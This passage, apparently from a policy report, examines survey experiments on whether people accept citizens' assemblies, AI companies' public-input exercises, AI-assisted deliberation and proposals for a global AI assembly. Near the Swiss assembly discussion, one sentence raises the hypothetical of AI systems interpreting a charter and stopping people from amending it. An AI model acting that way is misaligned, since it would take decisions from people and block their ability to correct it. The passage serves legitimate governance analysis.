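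If governments agreed to a worldwide vote on an AI charter, British Columbia's double threshold would be a sensible model. A similar rule for the 193 members of the United Nations might require 60 percent of all votes and a majority in at least 116 countries, so that a few very populous countries could not outvote the rest. Organisers would need a way to hold the vote in countries without free elections, and the charter would still bind people born after the vote.

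## Surveys and experiments on whether outsiders accept an assembly's decision

A referendum shows whether voters want a proposal, but not how much an assembly's involvement affected their votes, because the wording, the campaign and the government's popularity also matter. A survey experiment can separate these influences. Researchers describe a decision to many people, randomly assigning them versions that differ in one feature, and compare the answers. The groups should be alike in other respects, so a difference too large to be luck must come from that feature.

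These experiments measure perceived legitimacy, not whether an assembly has the right to decide. Perceptions still matter in practice because governments and developers would have to adopt a charter for AI systems before it could bind anyone, and they would find that difficult if most of the public thought the assembly had no right to decide.

### Two kinds of experiment

*Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?* (Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger, 2024) reports a conjoint experiment in which 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland each saw five pairs of imaginary assemblies and chose one from each pair. The assemblies varied in nine features at once, including size, method of selection, whether politicians sat alongside citizens, how large a majority backed the result, whether the respondent agreed with that result, and how much authority the assembly had. An assembly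 could advise elected officials, make a recommendation that then went to a referendum, or take a binding decision.

A computer combined the features at random, so the researchers could estimate the effect of binding authority as

$$P(\text{chosen}\mid\text{binding})-P(\text{chosen}\mid\text{advisory}),$$

averaged over all the combinations of the other eight features. Many respondents had never heard of such assemblies (40 percent in Ireland and about half in the United States), so everyone first received a video and a list of arguments about the designs.

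In a scenario experiment, which is simpler, each person reads one story about how a decision was made and then rates it. The conjoint method is better for learning which design people would choose in advance, and the scenario method is better for learning how they react after a decision goes against them.

### Binding powers

When people in the three-country experiment compared assemblies, they were 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose one with binding powers than one that advised officials. The effect is small, and Goldberg and colleagues say it does not amount to a general rejection of binding assemblies. But it hardly differed between the three countries, although Ireland has had several prominent assemblies and Finns trust their politicians far more than Americans do.

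People were also 5.7 points more likely to choose an assembly that mixed citizens with politicians than one of citizens alone. They preferred random selection to volunteers, large groups to small ones, and clear majorities to narrow ones. On the whole they liked assemblies, rating them 4.85 out of 7 as a way to involve citizens in political decisions. They seem to have wanted assemblies with safeguards, as an addition to parliaments.

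A forced choice could mislead if many people disliked both assemblies in a pair, so the researchers also had respondents rate each one. The ratings showed the same pattern.

Supporters of binding assemblies can reply that people are wary of anything new and would become less so with experience. This has some support in the data, as respondents who had taken part in an assembly were more open to binding powers. So were those who trusted other citizens to make political decisions. But only about 4 percent of respondents had taken part, and they may already have been enthusiasts. Even in these groups, Goldberg and colleagues found openness to binding powers but no real preference for them.

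An earlier conjoint experiment in Germany gave similar results. In December 2020, Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022), in *Catching the ‘Deliberative Wave’?*, asked 2,039 people to compare six pairs of forums. Most preferred forums that gave advice, either to officials or to voters before a referendum. The researchers had expected people dissatisfied with democracy, or who felt that politicians ignored them, to want forums with more power. These people objected less to binding decisions than other Germans did, but were mostly indifferent rather than in favor.

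Respondents in Germany also thought the subject mattered. They considered forums suitable for foreign aid and cutting emissions, less suitable for refugee policy, and least suitable for cryptocurrency, which the researchers had included as a technical issue that received little public attention. A charter for AI would be at least as technical, though far more people now have opinions about AI than had them about cryptocurrency in 2020.

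Support is lower when surveys ask bluntly about replacing politicians. In March 2020, researchers asked people in 15 Western European countries what they thought of having citizens chosen by lottery "make decisions instead of politicians". On a scale from 0 to 10, the typical answer was a little over 4. About 18 percent chose 0, a "very bad idea", and 6 percent chose 10. Replacing politicians is a more sweeping change than letting an assembly make a single binding decision, so these answers probably understate support for an assembly with one task.

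The 2021 survey that DemocracyNext cites seems to show the opposite, with majorities in four European countries wanting recommendations to be binding. The way the question was asked may explain this. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that people favour adoption almost by reflex when researchers ask whether politicians should adopt or dismiss an assembly's recommendations. It is easy to sympathise with citizens whose work a government might discard. In a conjoint experiment, people choose before an assembly has done any work, and they lean towards leaving the final decision to someone other than the assembly.

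### When the decision goes against you

People who get what they wanted will usually accept a decision however it was made, so the better test of an assembly's authority is whether it makes the losers more willing to accept defeat. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) reports a scenario experiment in which the decision went against what every participant wanted.

In one online experiment, 1,309 Irish citizens said whether Ireland should introduce a universal basic income of €200 a week for adults, replacing most other benefits. Each then read about an imaginary decision that went against their view, made by parliament in half of the stories and by referendum in the other half. A third of respondents read that no assembly had met. Another third read that an assembly had recommended the decision. The remaining third read that an assembly had sided with them but parliament or the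 voters had rejected its recommendation.

Respondents rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the result from 0 to 10. The estimates in the paper imply these averages:

| Final decision by | Assembly's recommendation | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | No assembly | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament | Against the respondent, and followed | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Parliament | For the respondent, and rejected | 5.0 | 5.6 |
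| Referendum | No assembly | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum | Against the respondent, and followed | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Referendum | For the respondent, and rejected | 6.9 | 7.0 |

An assembly clearly helped when parliament followed its advice. People who disliked the decision rated the process 1.2 points fairer and were 0.8 points more willing to accept the result, even though the assembly had also disagreed with them. This is the best evidence here that an assembly can reconcile people to a decision they dislike. It is also some evidence against Lafont's prediction that outsiders will have no reason to go along with a sample whose majority opposes them, although the experiment measured only how people felt, not whether they had reason to accept the decision.

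Averaged over all the stories, a referendum raised acceptance by about 1.1 points and an assembly by about 0.4. Losers accepted the result of a referendum held without any assembly more readily than a parliamentary decision that followed an assembly's advice. Germann and colleagues suggest that people may think it fairer to give everyone a voice than to give one only to a small group chosen by lottery.

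In the conjoint experiment, by contrast, adding a referendum to an assembly's recommendation made no clear difference to its popularity. The two results are compatible if people care little about a referendum when comparing designs but value having had a vote when a decision goes against them. The losers' reaction probably matters more for a permanent charter, because the charter would bind them indefinitely.

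None of the six stories let the assembly make the final decision. In the story that came closest, parliament agreed with the assembly and acted on its advice, so respondents may have been accepting parliament's authority as well as the assembly's. The experiment cannot show how much of the 0.8 points would have remained if the assembly had decided alone.

Nearly all the effect of the assembly came from people with little trust in politicians. Those with more trust rated the process about the same whether or not an assembly had met. Only about 40 percent of respondents could correctly recall both the process and the result after reading a short text about them, although the main findings also held among those who could. Outside an experiment, people may never hear of the assembly, as was true of about half the voters in Ireland's 2024 referendums.

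Similar experiments elsewhere support the finding that an assembly's effect depends on what happens to its advice. Germann and colleagues report that Hannah Werner and Sofie Marien found effects of about the same size in the Netherlands, using stories in which parliament always followed the assembly. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere tested what happens when politicians reject an assembly's advice. In their Belgian experiment on transport policy, an assembly made two recommendations, and its benefit shrank more when politicians rejected both than when they rejected one. Rejection could even leave people less supportive than if no assembly had met, whereas in Ireland it only removed most of the benefit.

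On this evidence, a global assembly may win little acceptance or provoke resentment if governments ignore it, as they largely did in 2021. Binding powers would guarantee that its decision took effect, but people are less inclined to choose an assembly that has them. An assembly followed by a referendum avoids both problems, and in the Irish experiment it received the highest ratings from people on the losing side, whichever side the assembly had favored.

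Saying that one accepts a decision is also easier than obeying it. Researchers studied compliance with an extension of a Covid-19 lockdown in an experiment with 2,088 people in the United States and Britain. Some respondents read that ordinary citizens had deliberated first, and the researchers concluded that such deliberation was unlikely to increase compliance during a health crisis. People might also have to give something up for safety under an AI charter, so this result is a reason not to rely too much on the more encouraging one about basic income.

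### Members who seem like you

Outsiders might trust an assembly because its members resemble them. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien report in *How minipublics can help democracy* that people who see the members as "people like them" are more supportive of the assembly and its results. Their evidence comes from a survey in which a representative sample of Northern Ireland residents read about a real mini-public on the region's constitutional future. The kinds of likeness that matter seem to depend on the issue. On a constitutional question like this one, community background presumably matters more than age.

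People who already like what an assembly recommends may be readier to see themselves in its members, so it is hard to tell cause from effect here. Researchers can avoid this problem by varying the membership at random. In late 2022, 1,308 Irish residents read another story about basic income, in which parliament always decided against their view. When they read that an assembly closely matching the population had first recommended the same decision, their ratings of fairness and acceptance rose by about 60 percent of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary. When graduates' share of the seats was 5 percentage points above their share of the population, the gain in fairness fell by about half and the gain in acceptance by more. When people who had started out on the other side of the issue were over-represented by 20 points, the gain disappeared.

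A five-point bias is small, and even the closely matched 2021 Global Assembly had an excess of highly educated members that large. But the story the Irish respondents read gave the exact size of the bias, and few people see such figures for a real assembly. Opponents could therefore reduce support for a well-balanced assembly by publicising a small flaw, while a badly skewed assembly could keep its support if nobody checked its membership.

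Outsiders would find it especially hard to see the members of a world assembly as people like themselves. Most countries would have one member or none, and the 2021 assembly had nobody from Japan. A Japanese reader of its results might still identify with members of her own age or occupation, or with those who shared her worries about AI. The Northern Irish finding suggests that this could be enough if people thought nationality was irrelevant to the decision, but they probably would not think so about a clause on who may command armed forces.

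### Whose support, and for how long

People poorly served by the present political system tend to support assemblies more. *Support for Deliberative mini-Publics among the Losers of Representative Democracy* (Pilet, Bedock and colleagues, 2023) compared voters in 15 Western European countries. Those who backed opposition parties supported mini-publics more than those who backed the government. Support was also higher among people whose background or views few politicians shared.

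When researchers asked voters in three American states about real mini-publics there, the average respondent was unsure of them or leaned towards distrust. People of colour, the poor and the young trusted them more.

This is good news for those who hope assemblies will reach people let down by elections, but it is a poor basis for permanence, because opposition supporters become government supporters when their party wins. If Pilet and colleagues are right that losing increases demand for assemblies, some of the people who favour one today would favour it less after the next election, when a permanent charter would already be in force.

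Some support for assemblies depends on the result people expect. In the German experiment, people were about 6.5 points more likely to choose a forum that had reached the conclusion they wanted. This and the forum's size were the two most important features. Goldberg and Bächtiger add that dissatisfied citizens cared about the result as much as everyone else, so their support would fall quickly if a forum decided against them.

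The 2020 survey in 15 countries included an experiment on the same point. Half the respondents saw how many of their compatriots actually shared their views on European integration, immigration and social benefits. The more agreement they saw, the more they wanted randomly chosen citizens to decide the question. Going from no agreement to complete agreement would have raised support by 1.4 points out of 10 for social benefits, but only about a third of a point for immigration. People apparently reasoned that a random sample would vote as the country would. The same reasoning would turn people against a global assembly if they knew that most of the world disagreed with them, as might be the case in a small country that relied on autonomous weapons.

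### Support for a global body

All of these respondents judged decisions within a country or state. They lived in 15 Western European countries and the United States, which together contain fewer than a tenth of the world's people. People who have never lived under an elected government might welcome an assembly as the first body to ask their opinion, or they might dismiss it as another foreign project. Answers from countries such as Finland give little indication of which reaction is more likely.

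The design that people liked best would also be difficult to copy globally. Americans, Irish and Finns preferred assemblies that included politicians and advised a parliament they had elected. A global assembly could include diplomats and advise the United Nations, but nobody votes for diplomats, and many of their governments did not win a free election either.

Support for other kinds of global institution would not show that people would accept a global citizens' assembly's final decisions. Someone who tells a pollster that she wants a world parliament may be imagining one whose members she could vote out, and someone who wants a more democratic United Nations may want her own government to have more votes in it. A yes could count as support for a citizens' assembly only if the survey question explicitly described accepting the final decision of a thousand strangers.

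### Permanence

None of these experiments varied whether anyone could later reverse the decision. Reversibility was not among the nine features that Goldberg and colleagues tested. In the Irish scenarios, a later parliament could have introduced or abolished the basic income at any time, and respondents were not asked to suppose otherwise.

That probably affected their answers. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people who lose a vote to keep accepting the system that produced the result. One reason they accept it is that they may win next time. A respondent who rated her acceptance of the basic income decision a 6 may have been counting on a different government in five years. If so, part of the acceptance in these studies depends on the chance to reverse the decision, which a permanent commitment would remove.

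An experiment on this would be easy to run. Researchers could ask people whether AI systems should ever command armed forces, and then tell each of them that a global assembly had voted against their view. Half would read that a later worldwide vote could change the clause, and the other half that nobody could ever change it. If answers varied as much as they did in Germann and colleagues' study, where the standard deviation was 2.58, the number of people needed in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a point would be

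$$\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2.58^2}{0.5^2}\approx 418.$$

The whole experiment would need fewer than 850 people, well below the number who took part in Ireland. Adding a version in which the assembly only advised would show whether people object more to permanence or to binding powers.

It is hard to predict how making a decision permanent would affect whether losers accept it. Permanence might make them angrier, because they could no longer hope to win. It might also make them say that they accept the decision, because people often resign themselves to what they cannot change. Germann and colleagues asked, "How willing are you to accept the decision?" A person who believed the assembly had the right to decide could give the same answer as a person who had given up. Researchers would need to ask separately whether the assembly had the right to decide, whether the respondent would vote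 to repeal the clause if she could, and whether she would help others get around it.

Even then, respondents would be reacting to a paragraph they had read a few minutes earlier. Germann and colleagues note that no experiment has shown how people would respond if politicians repeatedly ignored assemblies over the years, and the same difficulty applies to a decision that people had to live under for decades. Researchers could follow the same respondents for a year or two after a real assembly's decision took effect, but only for decisions that a later government could still reverse.

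## What AI-focused public deliberations have asked, found and changed

Participants in those experiments judged hypothetical assemblies. Since 2022, AI companies, universities and charities have asked members of the public how AI should behave, and some companies have changed products or rules afterwards. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic would be among the developers asked to adopt a charter, so their use of public input so far is relevant.

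Hardly any of these exercises were citizens' assemblies. Several were consultations, in which an organiser collects people's views individually, without deliberation. Some organisers tried to recruit a sample that matched a country's adult population, while others asked the users of a product, who are not typical of people in general.

### Meta's Community Forums

According to Meta's list of its forums, the company began in 2022 with a pilot in which 257 people from five countries discussed climate misinformation. That December, it worked with Stanford University on a deliberative poll about bullying and harassment in virtual reality. *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* reports that more than 6,300 social media users from 32 countries, with China the main absence, spent a weekend discussing 56 proposals in 23 languages. Software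 moderated the small groups, and Meta used the same method for its later forums on AI.

The main question was how far a company should police virtual spaces that only members can enter. Support for giving platforms access to video from these spaces rose from 59 to 71 percent during the weekend. Participants were less keen on harsh penalties, and only 43 percent would have removed a space after repeated bullying. Meta says the forum directly influenced its decision to offer "mute assist", a form of automatic speech detection, to people who build public worlds on its Horizon platform. This was a small effect for an exercise of this size.

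Meta's October 2023 forum was about chatbots. The Behavioural Insights Team, which helped run the forum, says that Meta sponsored it. Meta also chose the four countries: Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) that the polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,344 people from its online panels, a third of whom said they were interested. Of those surveyed, 1,545 (about 9 percent) deliberated. A control group of 1,108 answered the questionnaires without deliberating.

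Chang and colleagues call the participants "highly representative" of the four countries and weight the results by age, gender and education, but this weighting cannot correct for a shortage of people who have no interest in AI. People join YouGov's panels by choice, and about 60 percent of the participants had already used ChatGPT, which was then less than a year old.

The 38 proposals covered questions such as whether chatbots should disclose that they are bots and whether people should be allowed to use them for romantic relationships. All were based on the premise that companies would build chatbots. After deliberating, more participants in every country thought AI had a positive impact, with the share rising from 50 to 54 percent in the United States and from 66 to 75 percent in Spain. Learning about a technology may well make people less afraid of it, but so could an agenda about how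 to improve a product.

Meta says in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the forum's results informed its approach to what chatbots remember and helped persuade designers to make a more neutral style the default. It reports an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use people's past conversations, as long as users know about it. People may have wanted this, but the finding also suits a company that sells personalised services, and Meta alone decided which results to act on.

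Two more forums followed. In October 2024, 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a user. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that they supported agents that remember past conversations and preferred agents adapted to their own culture to standardised ones. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) stresses that these were five separate national deliberations. Meta names no product change that resulted. However, the lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* says the company promised to disclose more about how it uses the results, and that the lab would hold calls to tell past participants what Meta had done.

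In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for a forum of 503 people in India and the United States. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were happy to let AI agents do low-risk tasks but were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to those tasks if, for example, the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports similar findings and again doesn't mention any resulting change.

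### What OpenAI asked for and what it adopted

In OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), the company's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically how AI systems should behave. Each team had to involve at least 500 people. OpenAI said the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding".

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes the work of ten teams chosen from nearly a thousand that applied. Most of the ten struggled to reach people with poor internet access, and some found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI. One team found small groups who objected strongly to any restriction on what AI assistants may answer, and majority voting overrode them. But the same team also produced guidelines, including one on vaccine information, that had more than 72 percent support among Democrats,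 Republicans and independents alike.

OpenAI then formed a team to bring public input into its models. The team's main published result so far, *Collective alignment* (2025), concerns the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between five and twenty prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. Participants had to be able to read English and did not discuss the answers with each other.

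An OpenAI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Participants were not asked to review the document itself, so this figure doesn't measure how many of them endorse it. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had also learned from earlier data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training instead of from the rules.

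OpenAI adopted some of the changes that its researchers and models derived from the disagreements, postponed others and rejected the rest. It says it is less likely to change rules that rank higher in its hierarchy. That is understandable in a company responsible for safety, but a charter's clauses would rank at the very top, where the public has had the least influence. Landemore, who advised the 2023 programme, thinks the programme fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have done.

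### A public constitution for Claude

Anthropic came closest to letting the public write a charter. In 2023, it and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They sought a group that roughly matched American adults in age, gender, income and geography, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on proposed rules or add their own. They could see other people's suggestions but did not debate them.

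Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the public agreed with parts of the company's constitution and had different preferences elsewhere. Anthropic then trained a model on the public's version, and Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that this model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's constitution. The method appealed to the organisers because written principles directly steer the model and the public can read them, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*.

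The experiment shows that a developer can use public votes to shape how a working system behaves, which any charter would require. But it did not commit Anthropic to repeating the exercise. Landemore notes that when the company published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it had consulted the model itself and a handful of outside experts, but not the public.

Anthropic did consult its users on other matters. In December 2025, an AI interviewer asked them what they wanted from AI, whether AI had provided it, and what they feared. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that participants came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* puts their number at 80,508 and adds that Claude sorted their answers into categories. Anthropic says the interviews help shape how it builds Claude, but participants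 did not get a vote on anything.

The Collective Intelligence Project has run Global Dialogues, repeated rounds of questions about AI for people in many countries. Repeating a consultation can show whether opinion has shifted, which a single assembly cannot do. One round, described in the project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, asked what people wanted from AI agents and accompanied the project's work on the November 2025 forum. The project also ran an American deliberation on what would count as politically unbiased AI. Its *Democracy and AI* argues that no group of experts could write a definition acceptable to all sides.

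### Assemblies that universities organised

The best example of an actual citizens' assembly on AI is one that met over two weekends in November 2025 in French-speaking Switzerland. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz paid for it. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of who dropped out at each stage. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses and received 734 completed questionnaires. Of those respondents, 177 were willing and able to attend all four days, and the organisers chose 40 of them by weighted lottery.

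People on the political right were less likely to volunteer. They made up 11.2 percent of the respondents who gave their political position but only 6.8 percent of the volunteers who did. The lottery took politics into account and raised their share to 8.1 percent, but it could not correct for the roughly 90 percent of recipients who never replied.

The members chose five issues themselves and wrote 20 proposals. The proposals included a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a label for human-made work, and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. On the last day, the members corrected the wording as an editor typed changes on a large screen. They approved only the French text, and the organisers say so in the English version. Any assembly working in several languages should take the same precaution. The proposals are advisory, and EPFL says its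 next task is to find ways to bring them into future debates.

The preceding survey is less encouraging for a global body. When asked who should have primary responsibility for governing AI, 31 percent of respondents chose the Swiss government, 7 percent chose international organisations, and 27 percent did not know. By contrast, the People's Panel on AI, a group of people from across England who met during the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, made a global governing body for AI its first recommendation (Davies 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*).

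An event in Edinburgh in March 2026 was a one-day meeting of stakeholders, though people sometimes count it as a Scottish citizens' assembly. University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) lists 99 participants from government, health care, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public, who sat at 13 tables. The university wrote the 16 recommendations, which it says were shaped by the discussions but are not a verbatim record. One recommendation is that the UK government set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI, according to Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

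Both universities stood to gain from what their events recommended. The Swiss members, whose main expert speaker was an EPFL professor, proposed lasting funds for AI research and named EPFL as one possible recipient. The Edinburgh report proposes the university as the standing assembly's partner and asks for long-term funding for the supercomputer it hosts. There is no sign that either host manipulated anyone, and the Swiss members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Still, people tend to recommend institutions they have just encountered. An AI company that hosted a world assembly could benefit in the same way, with much more at stake.

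Local deliberations on AI are becoming more common. *The Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly on Data and Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Rempel, Leeming and colleagues, 2025) reports on one in England, and *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists others in Utah, California and Snohomish. Rose writes that many people saw the earliest attempts as "nice to have" and that organisations easily kept them apart from their core decisions. His assessment deserves some weight because he worked on Meta's forums and is enthusiastic about the method.

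### Samples, discussion and power compared

| Exercise | Sample | Interaction among participants | Power over the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, virtual reality (2022) | Over 6,300 social media users, 32 countries | A weekend of small groups and expert sessions | Meta decided |
| Meta, chatbots (2023) | 1,545 people from online panels, 4 countries | Same method, each country separately | Meta decided |
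| Meta, AI agents (2024) | 887 people, 5 countries | Same method, each country separately | Meta decided |
| Six companies, AI agents (2025) | 503 people, India and the United States | Small groups and expert sessions | Each company decides |
| OpenAI grants (2023) | At least 500 people required per team | Varied, from chatbots to video discussions | Explicitly not binding |
| OpenAI, Model Spec (2025) | About 1,000 English readers, 19 countries | None | OpenAI chose which changes to adopt |
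| Anthropic, public constitution (2023) | About 1,000 Americans | Voting on one another's rules, no debate | Rules used to train one experimental model |
| Global Dialogues | People in many countries, repeated rounds | Mainly answering questions | Advice to developers and others |
| Anthropic interviews (2025) | 80,508 Claude users, 159 countries | None, each spoke only with an AI | Anthropic decides |
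| French-speaking Switzerland (2025) | 40 residents chosen by lottery | Four days in person, agreed text | Advisory |
| Edinburgh (2026) | 99 stakeholders | One day in person | University drafted advice to governments |

The largest exercise, which interviewed 80,508 Claude users, involved the least discussion because none of them met another participant. Forty Swiss residents, by comparison, spent four days together. The number of interviews also made them look more representative than they were. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.35 percentage points, but the results describe only Claude users who agreed to be interviewed. People who avoid AI on principle, cannot afford it or have no internet connection had no chance of being included.

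The gap would remain even if everyone who uses a popular system took part. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, according to Landemore, which is about one person in eight. If 65 percent of them voted for a proposal, worldwide support could be anywhere from 8 to 96 percent, by the same calculation as for people a lottery cannot reach. Users are the right people to ask about a chatbot's default tone, but a charter on autonomous weapons would affect people who have never used a chatbot.

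The companies also kept the final say, although few people trust them with it. Anthropic found that only 15 percent of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. In the Swiss survey, 10 percent trusted technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 57 percent for universities. Public input might raise that trust, but people who distrust a company may also doubt its account of what they said.

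### AI as moderator, translator and editor

A world assembly of a thousand or more people would need a large staff, and AI could do much of the work. The 2021 assembly employed more than fifty people for twenty small rooms. Meta's forums put eight to ten people in each group, so the 2022 forum must have needed roughly 700 groups.

Stanford's software moderated all the groups. It managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not spoken, intervened when somebody was uncivil and moved each group through the agenda. Near the end, it helped the groups write questions for the experts. Afterwards, 78 percent of participants thought members of their group had taken part fairly equally, and 73 percent thought the platform had tried to make sure the group considered opposing arguments. These ratings are good, but with no human-moderated groups for comparison, they do not show whether human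 facilitators would have done better. An automated moderator also follows its script even more strictly than the facilitators of 2021 did.

Translation between participants has been tested less. Anthropic's AI interviewer conducted interviews in 70 languages within a week, which would have been very hard to arrange with human interpreters, but each person talked only with the AI. Meta's forums on chatbots grew by adding a separate deliberation for each country, so a Brazilian never had to answer a German's objection.

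Translation software also works unevenly. An OpenAI-funded team from the Philippine news organisation Rappler had difficulty using speech recognition to transcribe discussions in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. In a mixed group, a French speaker might hear an excellent translation while a Hiligaynon speaker heard a poor one. Human translators also served members unequally in 2021, but a bad interpreter affects only one room, while poor translation by a model would affect every speaker of that language at once.

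The best-known experiment on summarising is the "Habermas Machine", which researchers at Google DeepMind and their colleagues described in the journal *Science* in 2024. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach agreement by exchanging reasons. It works in steps:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a political question.
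2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might share.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner from these predictions.
4. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system writes and selects a revised version in the same way.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. They preferred the AI-written statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were often less divided afterwards. The revised statements took account of dissenters' criticisms while reflecting the majority view. A virtual assembly that matched the British population produced similar results.

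This is good evidence that a machine can help a small group find wording it likes, but weaker evidence that the members agree on what the wording means. The system selects statements by predicted approval, and vague statements are often easy to approve. Members would still have to test each clause on difficult cases, as the Irish vote on the family showed.

OpenAI's later work on its Model Spec shows a risk of turning opinions directly into rules. OpenAI compared an automated procedure, in which a model studied people's rankings and proposed changes, with one in which a researcher read their comments first. From one conversation, the researcher realised that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated procedure missed. But reading everything by hand would not work for a much larger group. OpenAI also acknowledges that it did not take the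 final proposals back to the participants, so its interpretation may not match what they meant.

### Whose values go into the draft

A model that summarises a debate groups comments and selects which to keep. If the values reflected in its output differ from the participants', it may group or select comments badly even if it invents nothing. Landemore describes an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent, and some were more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey. They also tended to reflect a narrower range of moral views than exists across the world.

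These results suggest a bias to look for in a model's drafts, but they do not prove it exists, because a model may answer a questionnaire one way and still summarise other people's views fairly. For example, if members from several countries say that an AI system should not encourage teenagers to defy their parents, a model with individualist leanings might group these comments with others about manipulation and write, "AI systems must respect every person's autonomy." The members who made the comments could easily vote for that sentence, although an AI system that obeyed it might side with the teenager.

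Using one model everywhere would make such a bias worse, because it would slant every room in the same direction. Like the individual biases of community hosts, the slants of twenty human notetakers would largely cancel out if they were independent and similar in size, leaving a typical error in the average of only

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{20}}\approx 0.22$$

of the error in a single summary. Organisers could use several models, and Landemore suggests that a dialogue between them would at least leave a record of disagreements. But models from different companies may share the same tilt, and she concedes that a few laboratories would still control them. Those laboratories would also have an interest in what a charter allowed.

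A better safeguard is to keep people in charge of the text. Some participants in OpenAI's grant projects were nervous about AI writing policy. One team, Collective Dialogues, found that people still considered a model-drafted policy trustworthy and legitimate when experts selected among its clauses or people took a final vote. The Swiss assembly avoided the problem by working without AI, which is easy for 40 people who share a language. A larger assembly could let AI sort comments and prepare drafts, then ask commenters whether the drafts still contain their points.

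### Whether anyone approved something permanent

None of these exercises asked participants to approve anything irreversible. Meta can change what its chatbots remember, and Anthropic could train another model on different rules. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an evolving document". The Swiss assembly proposed that later citizens' assemblies help guide and assess how the authorities carry out AI strategies.

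Meta comes closest to claiming a lasting mandate. It says it designed the 2023 forum around underlying values so that the results could give "lasting direction" to many later product decisions, although it also promises to consider them alongside later forums. Many of OpenAI's grant teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some of that movement may be noise from small samples or altered wording, but if a single measurement of opinion is that noisy, it is still a poor basis for a rule that lasts for centuries.

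A large majority of participants in the Collective Dialogues project wanted to be able to change the AI policy they chose. A clause popular with several different groups said the policy should be "expanded on and updated regularly" as new issues arose, understanding improved and AI became more capable. On average, 85 percent supported it. They were discussing how an AI assistant should behave, and the researchers did not offer them a permanent rule as an alternative, so some might still want a permanent ban on helping to build a weapon that could kill millions. But this is the most direct evidence so far of what people want once they have deliberated about rules for AI.

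The Swiss members summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". They did not want AI systems to make decisions in their place and called for limits on how far these systems may decide alone. A permanent charter could impose those limits. But if AI systems also interpreted the charter and stopped anyone from amending it, they would be making the kind of decision the members wanted to leave to people.

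## Proposals for a global assembly on AI, and the authority each would give it

None of the main proposals for a global assembly on AI would give it permanent authority. Most would have it advise the United Nations or the international AI summits. The proposal that would give a body chosen by lottery the most direct power over AI systems is for an American council, whose choices would last two years.

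### Advice to the United Nations and the AI summits

In September 2024 Connected by Data, a British non-profit that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data and AI, set out five options:

- an assembly that reviews AI summits and international scientific reports
- an independent global assembly on AI
- a series of dialogues held in many different places
- an online process that uses technology to combine many people's views
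- adding AI to the agenda of deliberations that others are organising

All five proposed assemblies would produce advice, but it would reach decision-makers in different ways. An assembly that reviews a summit has an audience from the start, although the summit's hosts have already chosen the subject. An independent assembly could choose its own question, but it would have to find governments willing to respond, which the Global Assembly of 2021 largely failed to do.

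In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) hope for a permanent institution that would involve and educate millions of people. They think it could counter the nationalist race to build AI by bringing in members of the public, who have had very little part in the debate. Wilson is not a neutral judge, because his own foundation helped launch the existing Global Citizens' Assembly. Millions of informed people could put pressure on governments that a hundred assembly members could not, but the assembly itself would still have no power.

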